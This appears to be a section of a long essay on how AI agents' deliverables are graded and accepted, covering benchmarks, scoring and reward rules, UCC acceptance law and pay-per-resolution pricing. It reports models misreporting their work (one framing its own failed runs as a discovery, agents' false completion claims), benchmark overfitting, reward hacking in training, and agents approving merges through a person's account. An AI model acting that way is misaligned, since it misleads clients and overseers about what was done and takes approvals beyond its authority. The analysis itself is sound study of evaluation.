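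When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached about 16 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* both give 15.8 percent, while The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1. According to The Decoder, evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The higher figure matches 35 successes out of 218 and the lower one matches 38 out of 240, so the difference probably comes from grading the remaining projects later. Neither the Center for AI Safety nor Scale Labs appears to have published scores for Fable 5's successors.

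Some of the rise comes from giving agents more time and resources, not from better models. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first agents had an hour per project and little useful software installed. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a budget of $150 and a second agent that criticised its drafts as a demanding client might. This hardly matters to a client, who is buying the result, not the model. But a provider can't assume that Fable 5 would also succeed 16 percent of the time if run cheaply.

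The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with a model that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The Center set the model's threshold so that its verdicts matched the human pass rate on four earlier agents. The model was far too lenient on newer agents, passing 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's deliverables, where people had passed 6.3 percent, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.3 percent. It still ranked the agents in nearly the right order. One architecture project suggests why it was too lenient. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to catch this, and agents are still bad at using software in this way. Language models also tend to miss false claims of completion in written records,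 so a polished deliverable and a confident report may both mislead the same judge.

### Expert preference and the client's own standard

In OpenAI's GDPval, a grader with relevant experience compares a model's deliverable with a human's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Brand and Burnham report that the original evaluation used at least two human judges. The 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and include preparing a quotation for medical equipment and answering an enquiry about a pension plan. Experts in the field devised the tasks, which took people about seven hours on average.

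In February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won or tied in 74 percent of GDPval comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. In October, EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had given no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, so these may be the latest official figures.

GPT-5.5 thus matched or beat a professional in 85 percent of the tasks on GDPval and 6 percent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference must come from the work itself. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing documents and spreadsheets, which models are good at, while the Remote Labor Index has more animation and design. But the graders also answer different questions. A GDPval grader can prefer the model's price quotation to the human's because it is better written, even if both leave out the delivery date and neither is fit to send.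 Graders on the Remote Labor Index at least judge whether a client would accept the work, although Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how evaluators on either benchmark put themselves in the position of a paying customer, or whether superficial features sway them.

A public benchmark can also become a target. Mercor's *OTS Held-Out GDPval Leaderboard* compares scores on the published tasks with scores on an extended set. Opus 5 drops from 85.6 to 62.9 percent and Grok 4.6 from 86.0 to 61.8. Harder tasks could explain the drops, but difficulty alone would not obviously explain why Fable 5, which scores lowest of the five listed models on the published tasks, scores highest on the extended set. Some of the models seem to have become better at the published tasks than at the work those tasks represent.

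Some organisations have started to grade agents as they would their own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) work at the research group Epoch AI, and in *We tried to automate Epoch* they gave models tasks that people regularly do there. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria for a human employee, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 put too much information into a graphic that was meant to be in Epoch's style, even though it had plenty of examples to follow. Epoch did not want the busier chart, though someone outside the organisation might have preferred it.

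Newer models haven't changed the verdict. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the employee standard. The standard can be met, though. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

The media company Every (2026) goes further and is building a personal benchmark for each employee, arguing that no public benchmark can test whether a model puts commas where that person would. Grading by personal taste seems reasonable when someone is choosing a tool for their own use, but it would be strange to impose that standard on a provider that had never met the employee.

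### Comparing the graders

Each grader is good at something, and the weaknesses differ enough that combining two of them can help.

| Grader | Cost | Consistency | Resistance to gaming | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Very low once someone has written it | Repeats the same answer, and the same mistake | Low if the agent can edit the test or guess what it leaves out | Counts, formats and exactly specified behaviour |
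| Language model as judge | Low | Good at ranking agents; too generous about acceptance in the Center for AI Safety's trial | Low against work that only looks right | Checking stated facts; a first look |
| Outside experts voting | About 34 minutes in total for three evaluators on the Remote Labor Index | High on obvious failures, lower on close calls | Fairly high, but a short inspection can miss hidden defects | Ordinary professional quality |
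| Client's own specialists | Their working time | Varies from one reviewer to another | High against the agent, low against a client that wants to avoid paying | House standards, maintainability and taste |
| Named certifier | A fee, which may be large for a small job | Depends on one person | High if neither side controls the choice | Skilled judgements that affect payment |

Gaming usually means that an agent satisfies the grader without doing the work. In a contract, the client can also game the grading to avoid paying, by choosing a hostile reviewer or writing a test that nobody could pass. An evaluator has no such motive because it owes no one a fee. So although a client's own specialists can be the best graders of work done inside the firm, they are a poor choice for deciding whether an outside provider gets paid.

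Scale Labs complain that human grading is slow and expensive, which is true for a laboratory that wants to score 240 projects for every new model. But a client with one migration could buy half an hour of an expert's time for a small fraction of what the migration costs. For a $20 job, expert review would cost too much, and an automated check plus a right to a refund is probably the best anyone will get.

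### When matching a professional is the wrong bar

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both compare an agent's work with a human professional's. That comparison makes sense for forecasting what AI will do to jobs, but it can set too low or too high a standard for a particular order.

The standard of human professional work is too low when the client asked for more than professionals usually deliver. A careful contractor who moved 9,990 of the 10,000 records by hand might be doing well by the standards of the trade, but clause 1 of the improved order calls for every record, so both the contractor and an agent that did equally well would be in breach. The human deliverable may also have defects that its original client never noticed or chose to overlook, and an evaluator who uses it as the reference may carry them into the standard.

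A professional's standard is too high when the client wanted less. Someone who orders a rough floor plan to see whether a sofa fits can't fairly complain that an architect would have drawn it better. Price can indicate what the parties meant, and under the United Kingdom's Consumer Rights Act it is a factor in whether digital content is satisfactory. But when an agent does the work, a low price is weak evidence that the client agreed to less, because it may reflect cheap computing. A provider that charges $2,000 for a job that consultants would do for $10,000 has not warned the client to expect only a fifth of the records.

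For some work, the standard "as good as the human version" misses what the client needs. The maintainers objected to some changes that solved the problem but did not follow the project's conventions, a mistake a professional from outside the project could also have made. A client may also want an agent's migration to include a complete log of every change, which few would ask of a person.

Comparison with a human professional is most useful where the order leaves something unspecified. *Contracts* tells jurors that someone who promises a service must perform it in a "reasonably diligent, skillful, workmanlike and adequate manner". If the order doesn't specify how readable the import script must be, it is sensible to look at what competent programmers do. But if the order requires Library A, what other programmers would have used matters only as evidence of how little the client has lost.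 Whoever judges the work should therefore apply the written requirements first, then the purpose behind them, and use the comparison with professional work only for what remains.

### Choosing a grader for each requirement

A client doesn't have to pick one grader for the whole deliverable. Before the provider starts work, the two sides could go through the order like this:

1. For each requirement, ask what someone would need in order to judge it: a count, professional skill, knowledge of the client's business, or only an opinion.
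2. Give the countable ones to an automated test that both sides have read. Run it on a sample that is known to be correct and on one with deliberate faults. If it fails the first or passes the second, repair it before anyone relies on it.
3. Give skilled judgements to a named person whom neither side employs, and tell that person the purpose of the work. The question should be whether a reasonable client with that purpose would accept it.
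4. Reserve the client's personal taste for the few things that really depend on it, say so in plain words, and have the client approve a sample early.
5. Let a language model look for problems, but have a person confirm any verdict that decides payment.
6. Show a human grader some work that the client has accepted in the past, without saying so. A grader who rejects a third of it is applying a stricter standard than the client does.
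7. Say what happens if a test contradicts the order, and who pays for the grader's time.

The sixth step uses the correction from the experiment with the maintainers. It takes an hour or two, so it is worth doing for a provider that expects to hand over work every week, but hardly worth it for a single job.

For the migration, the improved order already lets a comparison script decide whether every record has arrived. The parties could add a seventh clause:

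> 7. The comparison script's result determines whether the provider has met clause 1, unless that result contradicts this order. If the parties disagree about whether it does, or about any other requirement, the database engineer named below inspects the work and settles the dispute by judging whether a reasonable firm that needed these records for daily sales would accept it. The engineer gives written reasons, and the parties share the fee equally. The client alone decides whether it likes the layout of the migration report.

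The engineer would have little to do in the original dispute. The script would report 300 missing records, and a glance at the code would show the wrong library. Her opinion would matter if, say, the script had flagged thousands of telephone numbers because of their spacing, or if the client complained that it couldn't follow the documentation. Under clause 6, a decision against the provider on the documentation or the layout of the report would not cost it the whole $2,000.

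## Scoring work that is partly right

Under the order in the commission, each requirement now has an assigned judge, but somebody still has to combine the 20 verdicts into one result. The migration meets 18 requirements and fails two. Depending on the method, the result is 0, 90 percent or a fail.

### Three scoring rules

Let cᵢ be 1 if the deliverable meets requirement i and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be the weight that the parties give that requirement. They could then use any of these rules:

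- All-or-nothing: score = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ, so a single failure makes the score 0.
- Weighted share: score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).
- Must-pass with a threshold: the work passes if cᵢ = 1 for every must-pass requirement and the weighted share is at least T, a figure that the parties choose in advance.

All-or-nothing resembles perfect tender, except that a score of 0 leaves no room for keeping part of the delivery or for correcting the defect.

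The weighted share differs from substantial performance, although both tolerate small failures. To decide whether performance was substantial, a court asks whether the work served the purpose of the contract, not what share of the items the worker got right. The heating system in *Bolton v Mahadeva* could have met 19 requirements out of 20, including the right boiler and radiators, and still left the house cold. The weighted share is closer to the proportionate limit on payment that the Law Commission proposed in 1983.

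The must-pass rule works like a contract that makes a few requirements express conditions and leaves the rest to substantial performance. It is the closest match of the three, but the parties must decide in advance what matters, while a court can look back at what went wrong. If the client had marked only the file format as must-pass, the migration could pass with 300 customers missing. The threshold also has no real legal counterpart, because materiality depends on several circumstances, not on a ratio.

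Some benchmarks don't use a threshold. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, an attempt passes if it meets every criterion labelled "crux" or "critical", and partly meeting one counts as a miss. An attempt can fail any number of "major" and "minor" criteria and still pass.

### Scoring the migration

The table applies the rules to the migration as the provider delivered it, and then to a version where the provider imported the missing records but kept the wrong library.

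| Scoring rule | As delivered | With the 300 records added |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted share, equal weights | 90% | 95% |
| Weighted share, records requirement weighted 10 and the others 1 | 62% | 97% |
| The same weights, with credit for each record imported | 96% | 97% |
| Records must-pass, equal weights, 90% threshold | Fail | Pass |
| Records must-pass, equal weights, 96% threshold | Fail | Fail |

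Small changes in the weights can reverse a verdict. Suppose a delivery needed only a score of 85 percent to pass, with no must-pass requirements. The original delivery would pass with 18/21, or 86 percent, if the records requirement counted double, but fail with 18/22, or 82 percent, if it counted triple.

The fourth row shows a less obvious problem, which is that giving a requirement more weight can make a loss harder to see. A client that cares about its customers might raise the weight of the records requirement and also give credit for each record imported. But 97 percent of the records arrived, which is better than the migration's average on everything else, so the extra weight raises the score.

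A plain weighted share also doesn't account for requirements that depend on each other. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes how such a score can give credit for one criterion even when the work has failed another that the first depends on. If the order also called for a customer list sorted by region, a sorted list of 9,700 customers might earn full marks for the sorting, even though nobody could rely on the list.

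The improved order needs no threshold for payment, because its only condition is that every record arrives. A threshold is more useful to an evaluator who has to give a verdict on hundreds of jobs and can't argue about each one. None of these percentages determines how much the client should deduct.

### A pass rate and a score for the same runs

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of professional work, such as parsing company accounts or planning how a machine will cut a metal part. Experts contributed projects they had already completed, and a program scores each agent's deliverable from 0 to 1. The benchmark reports both the average score and the pass rate, which counts only tasks with full credit.

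Most tasks use what Sun and colleagues call "gate-and-score". In the metal-cutting task, the gate is a simulation. If the cutting tool collides with anything, the score is 0. Otherwise the grader compares the finished surface with a reference:

score = 0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2 mm)

A part with 80 percent of its surface within 0.3 mm and all of it within 2 mm would score 0.86. This score counts towards the average but not the pass rate.

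Gates can be harsh. One task gave the agent an orchestral recording and asked for a printed score, a MIDI file (a digital record of the notes) and a screenshot. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file, but the grader could not confirm the other two items, so it gave the agent 0 without comparing any notes. Partial credit can also be generous. In a simulation of plastic moulding, the same model earned 0.476 although it had estimated some values it was supposed to take from the simulation. A client who had paid for simulation results would probably object more to estimated values than to missing ones.

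The current version, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has 122 public tasks. As of late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, with a pass rate of 45.9 percent and an average score of 77.4 percent. If both figures are right, it completed 56 tasks and averaged about 58 percent on the other 66. Snorkel AI describes the graders as deterministic, though Sun and colleagues had found that 6.8 percent of the published workflows used a model as judge.

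The choice of measure also changes the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 37 tasks and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, running in Codex, completed 36, but MiniMax had the higher average score, 58.9 percent to Sol's 48.4 percent. A client that can use only finished work has little reason to prefer either. A firm whose staff will finish incomplete work might prefer MiniMax, if the points it earned represent work the staff would otherwise do.

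In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, an agent passes only if its work meets a threshold on every metric. Most runs that scored higher than the human reference solution still failed because they missed at least one threshold.

Partial scores are most informative when almost no agents pass. On the 38 hardest tasks in the June results from Sun and colleagues, most agents had a pass rate of zero, but their average scores ranged from 0 to 11.2 percent. The pass rate alone would not have distinguished these agents from each other.

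### Credit by checkpoint

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives agents 108 computer jobs that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim through an old web portal, find the right amounts among messy receipts, and notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes the task. The earlier version scored jobs only as pass or fail, which the developers found too coarse for long jobs because an agent that did nothing got the same score as one that did nearly everything but missed a final check.

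Jobs now have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. The grader inspects the final state of the computer and doesn't require the checkpoints to be reached in a particular order, so an agent that finds a different route can still get full marks. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 percent of the jobs and had a partial score of 54.8 percent. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a completion rate of 21.2 percent and a partial score of 53.3 percent for Alibaba's largest Qwen-CUA model. The highest completion rate that Snorkel AI now lists is 44.3 percent, for Opus 5.

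Some of the gap between the two measures comes from arithmetic. An agent that met each of 27 checkpoints 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, would have a partial score of 97 percent but would complete only 44 percent of its jobs (0.97²⁷ ≈ 0.44). Real checkpoints aren't independent, but this effect helps explain why completion fell almost to zero on the longest jobs while partial scores stayed high.

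Checkpoints also need testing, because they can give credit for incorrect work. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent can earn the points with a driving route.

### What an agent learns from the score

Developers often improve agents by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. A scoring rule that works well for a leaderboard may work badly as a reward in training. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks, counts a task as complete only if the output meets every criterion, but notes that the share of criteria met can be more informative in training.

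With all-or-nothing rewards, every attempt at a hard task may score zero. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so they have nothing to reinforce if all the scores are the same. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral tried rewarding code by the fraction of tests it passed. Training was faster and discarded a third as much data as with pass-or-fail rewards, but Mistral warned that partial rewards could wrongly favour incorrect solutions.

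*Agnostics* (2025) shows how partial credit can go wrong. The researchers gave a model a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test, and 0.2 for one that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The model often output text saying it was writing a "draft", followed by a program that printed "0" regardless of the problem.

Printing "0" can earn a higher average score than an honest attempt. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a program that runs but gives the wrong answer scores 0.2, and a crash scores 0. If an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of solving the problem, a 40 percent chance of running but giving the wrong answer, and a 50 percent chance of crashing, it earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18 on average. A program that just prints "0" earns 0.2 every time, because it runs without crashing.

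Giving less credit for partial progress reduces the incentive to stop there. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) starts a failed program at −10 and adds 0.1 for each stage it reaches, such as loading the data or training the model. A program that gets through several stages scores higher than one that crashes immediately, but still close to −10. *RefineRL* (2026) takes the fraction of tests that a program passes before its first failure and squares it. Passing half the tests scores 0.25 and passing 90 percent scores 0.81, so the last tenth adds 0.19 instead of the 0.10 it would add without squaring.

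Partial credit can hold back learning even when nobody would call the result cheating. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed why a model can get stuck on half-right answers. In the simplest version of their model, the push that training gives an answer is

push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model gives a half-right answer 60 percent of the time, a fully right one 1 percent of the time, and a worthless one otherwise. If half-right answers earn half credit, the average reward is 0.31. Training reinforces each kind of answer in proportion to its frequency times the gap between its reward and the average, which is 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114 for the half-right answer and 0.01 × 0.69 ≈ 0.007 for the fully right one. The model therefore becomes much more likely to give half-right answers. With all-or-nothing rewards,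 the average is 0.01, so training slightly discourages the half-right answer and reinforces only the fully right one.

Shang and colleagues then trained a small language model on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model found one constraint much easier at the start, half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing rewards could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. In some cases, only partial credit did. All-or-nothing rewards also work only if the model occasionally succeeds on its own. For tasks where it almost never does, Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and then switching to all-or-nothing worked better than using all-or-nothing throughout.

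The migration has the same structure as the two constraints. Most of the records are probably easy to import, but the last 300 may need careful repair. An agent trained with credit for each record would earn 97 percent of the reward for importing the easy ones, and would have little reason to risk breaking those records for the other 3 percent.

### Rubrics as rewards

For work that no automatic test can check, developers increasingly use rubrics to calculate rewards. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the training program uses the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment in which training with these rewards made medical answers worse.

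After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, its coverage score, based on detailed rubrics of the kind used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness score, based on criteria written by doctors and kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text.

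The cause was visible before training began. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore leave out the difficult decision and more than make up the lost reward with easy additions.

They then grouped related criteria without changing their wording, and counted a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. This raised appropriateness after training from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Shorter answers barely helped (27.1), and changing the weights didn't help (25.3), which suggests that adjusting the weights may not fix a weighted share.

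Stricter grouping was not always better. When the researchers merged everything into a single group, appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as with their best set of several groups, but coverage was lower. About two thirds of the time, all the attempts that the program compared received identical rewards, which is the usual weakness of all-or-nothing scoring. Giving partial credit within each group worked about as well as requiring the whole group. The harm seems to have come from rewarding every small item separately.

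None of these changes brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. The experiment also used small models, single answers and model judges, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that carry out long jobs. In writing tasks, though, the weighted share did no such harm, and the equivalent measure rose by 16 points.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a reward close to the must-pass rule. The reward is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. Otherwise it is the weighted sum, unless the answer breaks a formatting rule. One essential criterion can therefore fall somewhat short without reducing the reward to 0. If the migration's records were the only essential criterion and a grader scored them 0.97, the agent would lose almost nothing for the missing customers.

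A provider training its own migration agent should therefore make the records criterion all-or-nothing, at least when the agent already succeeds at it sometimes. It should also keep a few of its clients' requirements out of the reward and check them separately, because the reward in the medical experiment kept rising while the answers got worse.

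## Accepting, rejecting and finding defects later

Whatever score a deliverable earns, the client still has to accept or reject it, and can accept it unintentionally. The most detailed rules on acceptance are in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code. They may not govern the migration, which is probably a service, but they cover what any client of an agent needs to know: how long it has to inspect the work, what it must say about a defect, and whether it can withdraw its acceptance.

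### Inspecting, rejecting and accepting

Under section 2-513, a buyer can normally inspect goods in any reasonable manner before paying for or accepting them. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Buyer's Right to Inspection of Goods* makes the buyer pay for the inspection but lets it recover the cost if the goods don't conform and it rejects them. The official comments, reproduced by the D.C. Council, add that a buyer who pays without inspecting the goods can usually still inspect them afterwards. A client that pays automatically on delivery can therefore usually still check the work.

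A buyer that wants to reject must do so within a reasonable time after delivery and promptly tell the seller (section 2-602). It should also give all its reasons. Under section 2-605 in Rhode Island Legislature's *Breach, Repudiation and Excuse*, the buyer can't later rely on a defect it left out if a reasonable inspection would have revealed it and the seller could have cured it. Between merchants, the same applies if the seller asks in writing for a full and final list of defects and the buyer omits one. Suppose the client rejects the migration only for the missing records, and the provider imports them that afternoon. The client could not then refuse the work over the wrong library, which anyone who opened the script would have seen.

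New Hampshire General Court's *What Constitutes Acceptance of Goods* lists the three ways a buyer can accept goods under section 2-606. After a reasonable opportunity to inspect the goods, the buyer can tell the seller that they conform, or that it will keep them even though they don't. The buyer can also accept by failing to reject the goods after that opportunity, or by doing something inconsistent with the seller's ownership, such as reselling them.

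A buyer that has accepted must pay the contract price and can no longer reject. Under section 2-607 it can still claim compensation for a defect, but it must prove the breach and notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered or should have discovered the breach. If it doesn't notify the seller in time, it loses every remedy.

The buyer can also accept some commercial units and reject the rest, but accepting part of a unit means accepting all of it. A provider that delivers 40 independent code changes has probably delivered 40 units, so the client could accept 35 and reject five. If the changes work only together, accepting one may mean accepting them all. In the migration, the client can't reject the 300 records, because it never received them. It has to accept or reject the database as a whole, though it might be able to decide on the written report separately. Listing the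 units in the order would avoid a dispute over what counts as one.

### Revoking acceptance

Section 2-608 lets a buyer undo its acceptance if a defect substantially impairs the value of the goods to that buyer. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Revocation of Acceptance in Whole or in Part*, the buyer can do this if it knew about the defect but reasonably assumed that the seller would cure it, and the seller hasn't. The buyer can also do so if it didn't know about the defect and accepted the goods because the defect was hard to discover or because the seller had given assurances.

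An agent's completion report may be such an assurance. A provider that forwards its agent's claim to have verified everything may get paid sooner, but it also gives the client a ground for revoking acceptance later.

The buyer must revoke acceptance within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have, and before the condition of the goods changes substantially for a reason other than the defect. Revocation takes effect only when the buyer notifies the seller. After that, the buyer must stop acting as the owner, according to LexPlug's *Hays Merchandise, Inc. v. Dewey*, a summary of a 1970 dispute over Christmas toys for a paint shop. This is easier with toys than with a customer database, which a firm has to keep using while it argues with the provider.

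### Test periods and deemed acceptance

The parties can argue for months about what a "reasonable time" is, so contracts for custom software often set a fixed test period instead. In a typical clause, the client has perhaps 30 days to run agreed acceptance tests and send a written list of failures. The supplier corrects them and the client tests again. After two or three unsuccessful rounds, the client may end the contract.

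Many of these clauses also provide for deemed acceptance, which treats the client as having accepted if it sends no list by the deadline or starts using the software in its business. This protects the supplier from a client that avoids paying by never finishing its tests. It is harsher on the client than section 2-606 when the deadline is too short for a proper inspection, because under the Code silence counts as acceptance only after a reasonable opportunity to inspect.

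Agents make short review deadlines more of a problem. An agent may finish in an hour what used to take a team a month, but the client doesn't read any faster. Five days may be enough time to review one market study but not fifty.

A client on a standard subscription is unlikely to have such a clause, because the vendor has promised access and not a deliverable. Faegre Drinker note that these contracts usually let the vendor audit the customer's use of the software but give the customer no right to audit the vendor's systems. They recommend that vendors provide detailed records of what their agents do, and that customers include their own reviewers' time when calculating what an agent saves them.

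### Merging code, using a report and saying nothing

When developers merge a code change, they add it to a shared version of the software. If that is a test version, merging is more like inspection than acceptance. OregonLaws' *What constitutes acceptance of goods* summarises a 1979 Oregon case, *Can-Key Industries v. Industrial Leasing Corp.*, in which a buyer's customer had used equipment as part of its initial inspection and the buyer had used it while trying to fix it. The court held that neither use was acceptance. By the same reasoning, a client should be able to run an agent's code to see whether it works without accepting it. After releasing the code to its own customers, the client will find it much harder to say that it was only testing.

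A client inspects a report by reading it. Sending it to investors under the client's own name looks like acceptance, even if nobody has told the provider. But the test of an act "inconsistent with the seller's ownership" fits files badly, because using a copy takes nothing away from the provider. A court would do better to ask whether the client has started to rely on the work for its intended purpose.

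An agent may also submit the approval. In *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), the technical lead of a London financial-software start-up examined two weeks of merges made under a rule that someone other than the author must approve each change. For 71 of the 263 merges, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through his account. He had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which were his.

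These approvals were internal to the company, so they didn't involve acceptance under a contract. But the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act makes whoever uses a program responsible for the results. If a client lets its agent approve deliveries, the client may accept work that no person there has looked at. Manji recommends keeping separate records of who had the authority to decide and whose account was used.

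### How thoroughly people review agents' work

A test period is useful only if the client would find the defects in the time allowed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people who knew Python each used a coding agent for six small tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants had been warned in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functionality, but they still handed over the faulty code in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

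Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. Seeing the agent fail helped only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task had come in between. These samples are small, and nobody in the experiment had to keep working with the code afterwards.

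Records from real projects are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 developers who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. The developers approved 28 percent of changes in their earliest reviews and 42 percent in their latest, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. This suggests that the developers got into the habit of approving agents' code, but Yu and colleagues concede that the code may have improved. A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found that approvals rose with experience, but it didn't find the expected shift towards lower-effort comments.

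Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the rate for human-written code. Both findings could be true if more changes now get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely. The reviewer's independence also matters. The developer who had set the agent to work was the only reviewer for 40 percent of the agents' changes, whereas 21.5 percent of human-written changes lacked an independent review.

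Human review was often light before agents arrived. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 agent-written changes. But in projects with changes from both agents and people, their counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' changes and 31 percent of those written by people. Some of the people counted as reviewers of agents' code were only giving the agent instructions, and others may have read a change without leaving a record.

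The volume is a problem even for careful reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written changes a week, but cautions that the figure does not measure how deeply anyone reviews them. Participants in the laboratory needed 10.8 minutes per task when they succeeded. At that rate, reviewing 1,300 changes would take 234 hours, or a full working week for about six people. Real changes are probably larger than the laboratory tasks.

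This evidence should affect how a court decides what a client "should have discovered". If most people miss a subtle fault after a reasonable inspection, a client that misses it has not been careless. A missing record is different because the client can check for it automatically.

### Paying when the customer stops writing

Several companies sell customer service agents and charge the shop for each conversation the agent resolves. Most of these companies count some conversations as resolved when the customer stops replying, which is a form of deemed acceptance.

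Fin, formerly Intercom, charges $0.99 for each resolution. A resolution occurs if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. After 24 hours without a reply, Fin assumes that it has resolved the issue. It reverses the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, even in another billing period. It doesn't charge if its last message was a question that the customer never answered.

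Salesforce, which completed its purchase of Fin in September 2026, charges $2 for its own Help Agent. *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the rules for counting an issue as resolved, as Salesforce executive Prasad Raje explained them. The conversation must have at least two turns, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. If the customer gives no feedback and doesn't ask for a person, the issue counts as resolved after two hours in a chat or ten minutes in a call.

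Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation. The resolution counts against the shop's paid allowance only if the model finds that the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* also requires a complete answer and a favourable assessment from a model.

A customer's silence is poor evidence that they are satisfied. Bill Staikos, a consultant quoted in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, asks who defines "resolved" when a customer gives up, escalates later or leaves unhappy. Salesforce promised in its launch announcement not to charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but under Raje's rules the promise applies only if the customer says they are unhappy. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why customers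 leave.

Fin charges the shop $0.99 even when a frustrated customer just leaves. It answers the same objection openly, advising shops to set rules that pass frustrated customers to a person sooner. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* includes a case that seems especially hard to defend. If a customer asks for a person, the software first asks for more details, and the customer then gives up, Fin can still charge for a resolution.

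The sellers' best argument is cost. Nobody can afford to have a person inspect a $0.99 job, and a fixed rule is cheap to apply and easy to predict. Raje says Salesforce chose its rules partly to minimise disputes, and that it will provide full transcripts if there is one. But transcripts can show only that Salesforce applied the rule correctly, not that the customer's parcel arrived.

Under deemed acceptance in a software contract, the client has agreed to the deadline and has to pay if it forgets to complain. In customer service, however, the shop pays when the customer stays silent, and the customer never agreed to the rule and has no reason to report a bad answer if phoning is quicker. Two hours is also too short to test many answers. A customer told that a refund will arrive within five days can't know by the evening whether it will.

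Zendesk's check deals with some of this, but a model can't confirm the refund from a transcript either, and in earlier tests model judges gave too much credit to a confident tone. The shop can do better by contacting a random sample of silent customers. If 15 percent of them still had their problem, the shop would really be paying $0.99 / 0.85, or about $1.16, for each problem Fin resolved.

### Three weeks after the migration

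Suppose the client used its original order, which had no test period. After reading that the agent had verified everything, the client looked up a few customers and began taking orders on the new database. Three weeks later, a salesperson could not find an old customer, and a count showed 9,700 records.

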